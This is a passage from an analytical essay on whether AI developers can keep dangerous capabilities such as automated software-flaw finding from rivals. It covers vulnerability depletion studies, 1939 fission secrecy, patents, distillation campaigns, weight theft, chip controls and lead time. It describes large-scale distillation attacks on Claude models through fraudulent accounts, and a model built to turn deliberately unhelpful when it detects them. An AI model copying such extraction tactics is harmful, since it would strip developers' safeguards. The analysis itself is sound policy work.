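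Repairs are often much slower than this. Lbath and colleagues cite a finding that a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of the company computers running the software. AI companies have warned, plausibly, that attacks could soon follow a published fix within hours. But Lbath and colleagues examined a decade of public records and found no noticeable change so far in the time from disclosure to attack.

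Trust in recordings comes closest to Hardin's pasture. A forger gains from a fake video, and the harm is spread among everyone who relies on real ones. If there is one fake for every hundred real recordings and viewers can't tell them apart, a viewer who believes a recording will be right 99% of the time. If there are as many fakes as real recordings, the viewer will be right half the time. A real recording of a crime is then much weaker evidence, even though nobody has altered it. People who falsely call real recordings fake do similar damage.

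One person's restraint does leave slightly more trust for others here. It's harder to say how fast trust regrows, and nobody has a figure for r. Banknotes give some reason for hope, because people still accept them after centuries of forgery, partly because of better printing and laws against counterfeiting. Cameras that sign their pictures might similarly help people trust recordings. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that image generators are now so cheap to train and run that there are too many possible abusers to police effectively. They would rather act against the platforms that spread abusive images than restrict the release of models. If they're right, trust is still worth protecting, but withholding one more image generator would protect very little of it.

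### The stock that defenders want to exhaust

Defenders would like to eliminate the stock of software flaws, whereas a fishery tries to preserve its stock of fish. Attackers benefit if the flaws last. So it matters a great deal whether finding and fixing flaws uses them up.

Faghani describes the pool of undiscovered flaws with a simple equation. Its yearly change is the number of flaws that programmers introduce, minus those that people discover and those that disappear for other reasons, as when a company scraps an old program. An emptied fishery stays empty because new fish come from existing ones, but an emptied pool of flaws refills from new code unless programmers stop making mistakes.

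Suppose programmers add 50 flaws a year to the pool of undiscovered flaws, and searchers find 10% of the pool each year, with no other losses. The pool settles at 500, where searchers find flaws as fast as programmers add them. If AI then makes the searchers four times as effective, they start finding flaws at a rate of 200 a year. The pool shrinks until it settles at 125, where they are again finding 50 a year. So if AI drains the pool, discoveries should surge and then decline, but the pool still won't be empty at the end.

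Flaws must also be fixed after they are found. If maintainers in this example can fix 80 flaws a year, the backlog of known flaws at first grows by 120 a year. Pesoli (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, thinks fixing flaws is becoming the main bottleneck, especially for open-source projects, whose maintainers get more reports, many of them poor, but no more money or staff. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, over 99% of the flaws the model had found were unpatched.

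### Twenty years of argument

The dispute over whether software flaws can be depleted long predates these models. In a 2004 workshop paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla asked whether the effort spent finding flaws was making software measurably safer. He used a public database to track the flaws found in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, from their release. If searchers were depleting the flaws, they should have found fewer as each system aged, but none of the four showed a statistically significant decline.

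He then grouped flaws by the year programmers introduced them, and only the flaws from 1999 showed a clear decline. When he pooled all the data, in a way he knew exaggerated depletion, he got a half-life of about two and a half years. He concluded that flaws might be depleting slowly or not at all.

Rescorla concluded that publishing a flaw can do more harm than staying silent, a view many security researchers disliked. Publishing a flaw, even with a fix, tells attackers about it while many machines are still unpatched. Suppose the resulting attacks cost $100 million, and that if attackers find the flaw first, their secret use of it costs another $20 million. Publishing then costs $100 million for certain, while silence has an expected cost of $120 million times the chance that attackers find the flaw on their own. Publishing is cheaper only if that chance exceeds 83%, and the chance will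 be far lower if the pool is vast, because two people will seldom find the same flaw. Rescorla allowed that the result might change if companies could fix flaws without revealing them, or if users installed patches automatically.

Whelan (2004) replied with an analogy on the mailing list where Rescorla had announced the paper. A man in a leaking boat starts bailing, notices that the water isn't going down, and decides to trim the sails instead. The reply works well for software in general, where new flaws keep coming in, but less well against Rescorla's data. He followed individual releases, each with a fixed set of flaws, so new flaws couldn't explain why he saw no decline.

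Ozment and Schechter gave a better reply in 2006, using better data. The database Rescorla used often didn't record how far back a flaw went. In *Milk or Wine*, they traced flaws through the complete change history of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security. Of the flaws already present in a version released in May 1998, people reported 58 in the first half of the seven-and-a-half-year study period and 28 in the second half. Using a statistical model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that searchers had found about 68% of the original flaws by the end of the period, which would leave roughly 40.

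The decline was slow. Half of the old flaws that people eventually reported had lasted at least 2.6 years. Ozment's earlier analysis, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had suggested faster depletion, but the larger data set corrected that result. Ozment and Schechter had no measure of how hard people were looking for flaws, so some of the decline could have come from fading interest. But a later study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, covered 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser, and found that both became less vulnerable with time. It also found that today's programmers don't necessarily write safer code, which suggests that removing old mistakes accounted for at least part of the improvement.

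*The Life and Times of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Their Exploits*, published by the research institute RAND in 2017, reported that zero-days, flaws that the software's maintainers don't know about, stayed secret for 6.9 years on average after someone first found them. A quarter stayed secret for less than about 1.5 years, and another quarter for more than 9.5 years. The Intercept (2017) reported that serious flaws didn't come to light any faster than minor ones. But an industry source quoted in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* put the average closer to one year.

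RAND also estimated that outsiders rediscovered about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile each year. At that rate, a flaw has a 44% chance of being rediscovered within ten years, and it takes about 30 years to reach the 83% in the example above. This fits Rescorla's picture of a large pool of flaws that few people search, but it would also fit a smaller pool in which searchers look in different places.

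At one extreme of the debate, *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) argues that the supply of flaws is infinite and constructs a program to prove it. It builds on work by Spring and Illari, who used a computer science result that no single procedure can decide for every possible program whether it behaves in a given way. This result rules out a perfect flaw-finder for all software, but it doesn't show that a particular browser has infinitely many flaws. A program written to contain endless flaws is also a poor guide to software whose developers tried to avoid them.

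### What AI has found so far

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, offers the most optimistic reading of 2026. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called the browser's security defects "finite" and said that defenders could "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that a search with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security flaws in Firefox 148, and that a later search with an early version of Mythos Preview led to fixes for 271 in Firefox 150. Mozilla says it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

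These numbers don't establish that. The stronger model found about twelve times as many flaws as the weaker one had found in the same browser shortly before, perhaps partly because the search was more thorough. Anyone who had taken the 22 fixes as a sign that Firefox had few flaws left would have been wrong, and the same could be true of the 271. Mozilla does have one good argument, that it had seen no bug an elite human researcher couldn't have found. If stronger models find only more flaws of the same kinds, they may eventually find them all.

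OpenBSD shows the same difficulty. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the model on it about a thousand times for under $20,000. The model produced several dozen findings in addition to a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answers ordinary internet connections. The bug is in a feature added in 1998, so it may or may not be among the old flaws that Ozment and Schechter counted. Either way, OpenBSD was not nearly free of flaws, even though the number of reports had declined for two decades. Statistical models like Ozment and Schechter's estimate how many flaws are left for the kind of search people have been doing, and a better searcher can find flaws outside those estimates. Similarly, oil companies can report larger reserves after they learn to drill deeper, though the ground holds no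 more oil than before.

Across all software, Lbath and colleagues found that the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026. A growing share had critical or high severity, and reports of severe bugs at least a decade old became several times as common. Faghani's equation predicts such a surge when searchers suddenly improve, but the first year would look the same if the supply of flaws were unlimited. Lbath and colleagues call depletion an open question, and one year of data can't settle it. It would help to know whether each new, stronger model finds fewer severe old flaws than the last, given the same code and budget.

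A given kind of searcher can probably find only a finite number of flaws in a fixed piece of code. The slow decline in flaws found in OpenBSD is hard to explain otherwise. Software as a whole has no such limit, because people keep writing more of it. Defenders can hope to reduce the number of flaws and keep it lower, but this takes continual work.

AI also weakens Rescorla's case for leaving flaws alone. RAND measured a low rate of rediscovery when few people could search for flaws well. If thousands of people run similar models over the same code, they will presumably find many of the same flaws. If the yearly chance of rediscovery rose from 5.7% to 50%, the cumulative chance would pass 83% in under three years. Early repairs therefore matter more as the capability spreads.

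This gives a developer a reason to restrict the capability for a while. Unlike a reef's owners, who keep people out so that less gets taken, the developer wants the flaws to run out quickly, so it should give access to as many people as it can who will repair what they find. It has reason to keep attackers out because an attacker who finds a flaw and keeps quiet leaves it in the software, where the next attacker can find it too.

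## Whether a developer can keep rivals out

A developer that wants to stop its rivals from getting a dangerous capability can keep its method secret, patent it, or put conditions in its contracts with users. It can also guard the model's weights, try to limit the supply of chips, or ask a government for a rule. Each of these measures stops some people, but Schmidtz's argument needs someone who can exclude those who would otherwise do the damage. The hardest of them to exclude is a rival that works out the capability for itself.

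### Secrecy

A developer can keep its methods secret without anyone's permission. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it published nothing about the model's size, hardware or training method, and gave both competition and safety as reasons. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues also describe an AI laboratory that tells its staff only what their work requires.

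Physicists tried secrecy in 1939. They had just learned that a neutron can split a uranium atom, and wanted to know whether this fission releases more neutrons. If it does, those neutrons can split more atoms in a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted to keep the answer from Germany. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* uses letters and cables to reconstruct what followed. Szilard approached Enrico Fermi at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that he might later cable to propose secrecy. Two days later, Fermi also wrote to Paris. He mentioned that he was working on fission but did not mention secrecy.

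No cable came for weeks, so in March the French group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had independently found the same thing and just asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold their papers.

Szilard kept trying, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases. Under his group's plan, authors would send papers to journals to establish who was first, and the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. By early April, several American laboratories, the editor of the *Physical Review* and two leading British physicists supported the plan.

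Joliot-Curie refused. He disliked secrecy on principle, and his group doubted that everyone would keep to a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also thought that copies would reach Germany anyway. They believed the secret was already out, because an American news service had reported on 24 February that a Washington laboratory had seen neutrons from uranium, but the laboratory had actually seen a harmless side effect. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account, instead attributes the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review*. Weart worked from the French papers, so his account is probably more reliable.

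On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research.

A second attempt at secrecy, in 1940, went better. Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant that a reactor could use it. Columbia's George Pegram asked Fermi to keep the measurement secret. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption, wrongly concluded that it was too high, and spent the war trying to get enough of a rare form of hydrogen instead. In June the physicist Gregory Breit began to vet American papers on fission before publication. His committee had no legal power, but Smyth judged it very successful.

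Scientists who had opposed secrecy six months earlier accepted it now that Germany was overrunning France. But the committee controlled only what Americans published. Weart lists researchers in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union who all worked out, between June 1939 and February 1940, that a reactor would run if they could find a suitable material to slow the neutrons. None of them had published the idea. Keeping the carbon measurement secret worked only because the Germans got their own measurement wrong, and a developer can't count on its rivals making similar mistakes.

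### Announcing that it can be done

The French estimate was too high, but it still led governments to start programmes because it persuaded people that the work was worth doing. A developer that announces a new AI capability may similarly persuade its rivals that the capability is worth pursuing, even if the announcement reveals nothing about the method.

Suppose a rival is considering a project that would cost $100 million and be worth $300 million if it succeeded. Its managers think the chance of success is 25%, since nobody knows whether the project is possible. The expected value is $75 million, so they don't start. Then another company announces that it has succeeded, without revealing any technical details. The managers now put their own chance at 70%, which raises the expected value to $210 million, and they go ahead.

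An announcement can also show rivals which capabilities to pursue. Wasil and colleagues cite a finding that the release of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, probably sped up the spread of similar models by attracting publicity, revealing information about the method, and encouraging open-source tools. These effects are hard to separate. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview but published what it had found in OpenBSD and roughly what the search had cost, so any competitor could see that the capability existed and was cheap to use.

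Withholding research can also alert rivals. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped printing papers on fission. He concluded that the physicists who had written them were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

Anthropic could hardly have asked dozens of organisations to repair their software without the news leaking, and maintainers who weren't on its list also needed to know that better attacks were coming. The announcement was therefore probably worth making despite its drawbacks. A developer that plans no defensive work has a much weaker case for announcing what it has built.

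### Patents and licences

Unlike secrecy, a patent gives its owner a right against everyone who uses the invention, including someone who invented it independently. In return, the owner normally has to publish how the invention works, so a patent is a poor choice if that knowledge is dangerous.

In 1934, years before anyone discovered fission, Szilard applied for a British patent on a nuclear chain reaction. He wanted the patent kept secret rather than published, so he needed a government department to take it over. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the War Office turned him down on 8 October 1935 and the Admiralty accepted the patent in February 1936.

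The reactions Szilard had described in most detail don't work. By 21 December 1938 he had given up, and he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That same month Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin. Szilard hurriedly cancelled his withdrawal, and the patent stayed secret until 1949. Hahn and Strassmann hadn't needed anything in it, and a British patent had no force in Germany.

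Holders of gene-editing patents have used them more openly. In 2016 the Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, licensed its patents on the gene-editing tool CRISPR to the seed company Monsanto. The licence barred Monsanto from making sterile seeds, working on tobacco for smoking, or making gene drives, which are genetic changes that nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit, so they can spread through a whole wild population. This is close to the Labrador rule that Schmidtz admires, because the owner forbids a few harmful uses and allows the rest.

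Such a licence restrains a company that wants to sell its products legally, but does little to stop someone who never asks for one. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited with CRISPR. The patents hadn't stopped him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for illegal medical practice only in December 2019, after the girls were born.

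Patents look weaker still for AI. A developer can patent a particular training method, but not the general ability to find software flaws, and a rival may develop that ability by another method. To enforce the patent, the developer would have to prove that the rival used the patented method inside its own data centre. A patent also expires, usually 20 years after the application.

### Terms of service

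Terms of service bind only the people who accept them, so an outsider may ignore them. Google's Eric Schmidt said in 2011 that the company had built face-recognition technology and withheld it. Facebook later built a tool that let employees identify one another through a phone camera, and didn't release it either. In January 2020 *The New York Times* revealed that a small company, Clearview AI, was selling police a tool that could identify a stranger from a photograph. Clearview had collected about three billion pictures from websites, including Facebook and Google's YouTube.

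Google and Facebook then demanded that Clearview stop collecting pictures from their sites, a practice their terms forbade, but Clearview kept its database and went on selling to police. An Illinois law had more effect. It requires companies to get consent before they collect people's faceprints, and in 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit under it by agreeing not to sell access to its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. Google and Facebook's restraint may have delayed such a product by some years, but it didn't give them any control over who eventually made one.

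AI developers face a similar problem with distillation, which means sending a stronger model a large number of chosen questions and training another model on its answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. But OpenAI's terms generally forbid customers from using its models' answers to build competing models, and Anthropic treats such distillation as a breach of its own terms.

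In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of running more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

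In June, Anthropic told two US senators that almost 25,000 accounts linked to Alibaba had held more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. If all the accounts were active for all 45 days, each averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which is no more than a busy customer might have. A developer therefore has to look for patterns across accounts, and it may have answered millions of questions before it finds one.

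Three US security agencies supported the accusations in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and describes a grey market of resellers who disguise where requests come from. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3. Fable 5 was supposed to resist distillation. According to Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* (2026), it hides how it reaches its answers and becomes deliberately unhelpful when it detects an attempt.

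Most of this evidence comes from the companies that say they were copied and from their government. China rejects the claims, and Moonshot has denied building its models this way. Distillation is probably common, given how many separate campaigns the companies and agencies report, but it is much less clear how much of a rival's progress depends on it. The agencies call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, but a developer that depended on distillation would look similar from outside to one that made its own discoveries and also used distillation to save money.

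Defences against distillation may help. Anthropic says early evidence shows its new safeguards cutting the data that distillers obtain by 90% to 99%, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. A 99% cut to the Alibaba campaign would still leave about 288,000 exchanges, more than Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February. The same article reports an unverified claim that DeepSeek and Moonshot responded by turning to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If that is true, Anthropic's defences moved the distillers to OpenAI, and careful developers would all need similar defences to keep them out.

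Withholding a model prevents ordinary distillation, because outsiders can't query it. Limiting access to vetted users reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because an approved user could sell or lose logs of their conversations with the model. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillers buying logs of other people's conversations with AI models. If a model refuses to write attacks, distillers can't copy attacks from it, but they can still copy its general coding skill, and the ability to find flaws in code may follow from that.

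Critics also question the developers' right to complain. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that American AI companies are themselves accused of training their models on other people's work without permission. This is a fair reply to a claim of ownership, but it doesn't answer the safety argument, because a copied capability is just as dangerous whether or not the original developer copied too.

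### Guarding the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights has the model itself, rather than the imitation that distillation produces, and can remove its safeguards. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, they could leave a data centre in under four and a half hours. If the developer limited all outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, the same theft would take 23 days, and security staff would have far longer to notice it.

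Limits on access to a model become harder to enforce as more people have their own copies of its weights. In February 2023 Meta began sharing the weights of its LLaMA language model with approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download.

Employees can also take the knowledge needed to build the next model. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and the systems that run them. He had copied the files in 2022 and 2023. The law can punish a thief and discourage others, but it can't make the information secret again. Public evidence of stolen weights is much scarcer than evidence of distillation, perhaps because some victims don't notice the theft or prefer not to disclose it.

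Even perfect security protects only the developer's own copy. Security matters most if rivals are far behind and theft would let them skip the work, and least if they are about to reach the capability themselves.

### Chips

After the attempt to withhold the fission results failed, Szilard turned to uranium ore. In July 1939 he and the physicist Eugene Wigner worried that Germany might buy the large stocks that Belgium controlled in the Congo, and they asked Albert Einstein to help warn the Belgians. Physicists in any country could repeat an experiment, but they couldn't build a reactor without uranium.

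Advanced chips play a similar role in AI. They are subtractable because a chip in use in one data centre can't be used in another, and excludable because their maker can refuse to sell them. Controlling chips can also slow a rival that copies nothing, since it still needs chips to train its model.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Anthropic supports these controls and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them, because a company needs advanced chips both to train a model directly and to distil one on a large scale. The argument is partly right, because a distiller needs chips to train its own model. But the stronger model generates the answers used in that training on its developer's chips, so the distiller gets some of the benefit of chips it was not allowed to buy. Anthropic also gains commercially if its Chinese competitors have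 fewer chips, which is a reason to check its argument, though not to reject it.

Wasil and colleagues describe practical weaknesses in export controls. Buyers can evade them by smuggling goods or setting up shell companies, and in 2023 the US office responsible for enforcement was underfunded and used outdated technology. Controls also become less effective when better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing power.

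No AI developer can impose such controls by itself. It could buy many chips and leave fewer for others, but a few manufacturers decide whom to supply, and governments decide where those manufacturers may sell.

### A rule from the state

A government can forbid even independent rediscovery within its borders. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear material was "born secret", meaning it was classified from the moment anyone produced it, without an official having to decide. A physicist who worked it out independently had no more right to publish it than a government scientist did. From 1954 private companies could do nuclear research, but they needed a licence and a security clearance.

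Early in 1946, before that law existed, a group of physicists sent the publisher McGraw-Hill a book on nuclear physics. *A tale of openness and secrecy* quotes their assurance that a physicist of any nationality could already have learned its contents by studying Smyth's report and the recent scientific literature. If they were right, suppressing the book would have kept little from foreign physicists who had access to those sources.

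Export controls can cover information as well as goods, but they generally exempt basic research and anything already public. Wasil and colleagues point out that this may give a company a reason to publish information, because publishing it frees it from the controls. They give the example of the Liberator, a handgun whose design file circulated illegally in 2013. People can download such a file many times before anyone takes it down.

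Existing law may also fail to cover new ways of copying. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, US export controls didn't cover large-scale unauthorised distillation as of June 2026. Congress could change that, but a US rule would bind a company in Beijing only through its dealings with America. China has promised "countermeasures" if the United States uses the accusations to hold back China's AI industry.

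States have sometimes excluded others by treaty. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to seek them and got access to nuclear energy in return. Wasil and colleagues think the bargain depended on being able to distinguish peaceful technology from harmful technology. That distinction is hard to make for software flaws.

### Abstaining and appropriating

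A good test of original appropriation is whether a developer's measure would bind a rival that built the same capability without copying anything.

| Means | Does it bind an independent rival? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | No | The developer |
| Terms of service | No | The developer, with help from courts |
| Security of weights | No | The developer |
| Patent | Yes, for one method, in countries that granted it | Courts |
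| Chip controls | Yes, if the rival needs those chips | Chip makers and governments |
| Rule from the state | Yes, within the state's reach | Government |

By this test, secrecy, terms of service and security are forms of abstention, because a developer that uses them claims control only over what it made itself. It may slow its rivals down, but they can still develop the same capabilities on their own.

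A patent does appropriate something, but usually only one route to a capability. Chip controls appropriate an input, and a state rule can cover the whole capability, but in both cases it is mainly governments that can exclude others. So a developer acting alone can do little more than abstain. If Schmidtz's argument gives the developer a duty to exclude anyone, it can fulfil most of that duty only by asking a government to act. The government then has to decide whether the proposed rule would keep out careless developers or just the company's competitors.

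## How much time a restriction buys

A developer that can't keep its rivals from reaching a dangerous capability may still reach it first, and it can choose what happens in the meantime. Lead time is the interval between the first developer reaching the capability and the first rival without comparable safeguards reaching it. A rival that also restricts the capability doesn't end the lead time, but anyone who publishes an open-weight model with the capability does, because users can remove the model's safeguards.

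The adaptation buffer is the part of the lead time in which defenders can prepare before the capability is widely available. Suppose a developer reaches a capability in January but tells nobody until March, and a careless rival reaches it in July. The lead time is six months, but the buffer is only four, because defenders didn't know about the capability until March.

The term comes from a 2025 essay by the policy researcher Helen Toner, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She points out that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching a given level of performance falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a good gaming chip in a couple of years. To illustrate the effect on a permanent ban, she imagines that nuclear weapons needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would begin by monitoring a few enrichment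 plants and end up monitoring everyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She concludes that a permanent ban on a fixed capability would become more invasive and less effective over time, and that people should use the delay to prepare.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had similarly argued that limiting the spread of AI gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that such limits block good uses along with bad ones. They would put more effort into reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread.

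Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the spread of a capability, for instance by keeping new models private for some months, and researchers can improve their forecasts of which capabilities are coming. A good forecast lets defenders start preparing before the lead time begins. Her argument concerns people who misuse AI, and she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that humans can no longer control.

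### GPT-2

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 gives an early measurement of lead time. In February 2019 the company announced the full 1.5-billion-parameter model but published only the smallest version, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam.

In August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replica of the full model. They estimated that it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. Another student, Connor Leahy, had said in June that he had built a replica, but then decided not to publish it. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

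So the lead time was about six months, and for the last ten weeks of the restriction anyone could download a very similar model. It is hard to tell whether the six months helped, because GPT-2 did little visible harm. It wrote fluent paragraphs but often strayed off topic, and a spammer could probably have done as well by copying and pasting.

### Mythos Preview

Anthropic had a stronger reason to hold back in 2026. When it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it claimed the model had already found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's maintainers. Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Breakthrough* mentions a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg and a chain of flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, that could give an attacker full control of a machine.

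Anthropic ruled out a general release and gave the model to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits, according to Quartz (2026).

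Anthropic reported that by 22 May the partners had together found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, and that several were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic gave totals and a few examples but withheld the details of most flaws, because describing an unpatched flaw in detail would help attackers.

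This makes the claims hard to check. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier called the project a fantastic PR move and denied that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right, Anthropic had no lead in finding flaws. Anthropic concedes that many generally available models can find large numbers of flaws, but claims that Mythos Preview is better at finding the most sophisticated ones and at exploiting what it finds. This claim has support from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, which reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks from start to finish. The lead time that matters is therefore probably the lead in writing working attacks.

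The full restriction didn't last long. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced that about 150 more organisations would join. A week later, exactly nine weeks after the original announcement, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Anthropic did this by having a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answer questions to Fable 5 about certain subjects, including cybersecurity and biology.

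Only 18 days earlier, Anthropic had written that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for such a release. Its solution gives attackers and defenders the same weaker model, so it doesn't have to tell them apart. The Glasswing partners, by then roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, received Mythos 5, which Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* describes as the same underlying model with safeguards lifted in selected areas. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also planning a more standard way for vetted users to apply for Mythos 5, but had no clear timeline. Anthropic therefore ended the restriction on the model after nine weeks but kept the one on its cyber capability.

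### How many flaws people have fixed

A head start is useful only if defenders use it to fix flaws. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. A mailing-list message hosted by Openwall (2026) records the dashboard's figures from May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
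| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers had patched 6% of the flaws Anthropic reported by May and 12% by November. But Anthropic reported flaws much faster than maintainers fixed them, so the number waiting for a patch tripled. Maintainers fixed about 23 a week between the two dates. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

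The full list of suspected flaws is much longer. By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94% as real, though this includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers may choose not to fix. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 to maintainers without an outside review. The remaining candidates, about three quarters of the total, had been neither reviewed by an outside firm nor reported directly to maintainers. Someone who stole the list would have a very good guide to what to attack.

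The position may be somewhat better than these numbers suggest, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic may miss the fix. Many of the reported flaws are also less serious than Claude rated them. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two grades, while the maintainers put only 51.3% there.

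Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, checked the records when the project was almost five months old. He found that the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws while the detailed ledger behind it listed 202 as fixed, and that someone had already patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them to the maintainers. Anthropic has since made corrections, and its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the total of reported flaws fell between October and November because the company found many duplicates and stopped counting them. The true number of useful repairs is therefore uncertain, but every version of the count shows far more flaws than fixes.

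Patching is slow mostly because people have to reproduce each flaw, write a report, and design and test a patch. In open-source projects, those people are often volunteers. Severe flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that repair their own code can move faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used it with an ordinary public model to patch over 2,100 flaws, more than three times as many as the open-source maintainers had patched by November.

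### How soon others catch up

Anthropic expected other companies to match Mythos Preview soon, and OpenAI did so within weeks. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found it comparable, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance*, which relies on a report in Ars Technica. The tests included 95 security puzzles in which a model must break into a program or website, or crack a code, to find a hidden piece of text.

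This didn't end the lead time, because OpenAI also restricts its models. Axios describes OpenAI's scheme for cyber-capable models as similar to Anthropic's, and OpenAI later limited the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra. But the lead time no longer depended on Anthropic alone. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 without safeguards, Glasswing's partners would have had a few weeks instead of several months.

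The lead time will most likely end when open-weight models catch up, so the best available estimates of it measure how far they trail closed models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks and in simulated networks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warns that defenders have less time to prepare than they used to, and The Decoder adds that the open models are much cheaper to run.

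The research group Epoch AI estimates that open models lag closed ones by about four months in general, and by longer in cyber skills. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses an Epoch index that puts results from different security tests on one scale. The best open model on the index, the newer GLM-5.3, scores about where closed models did six to seven months earlier. AISI and Epoch used different tests, so the overlap between their cyber estimates makes both somewhat more credible.

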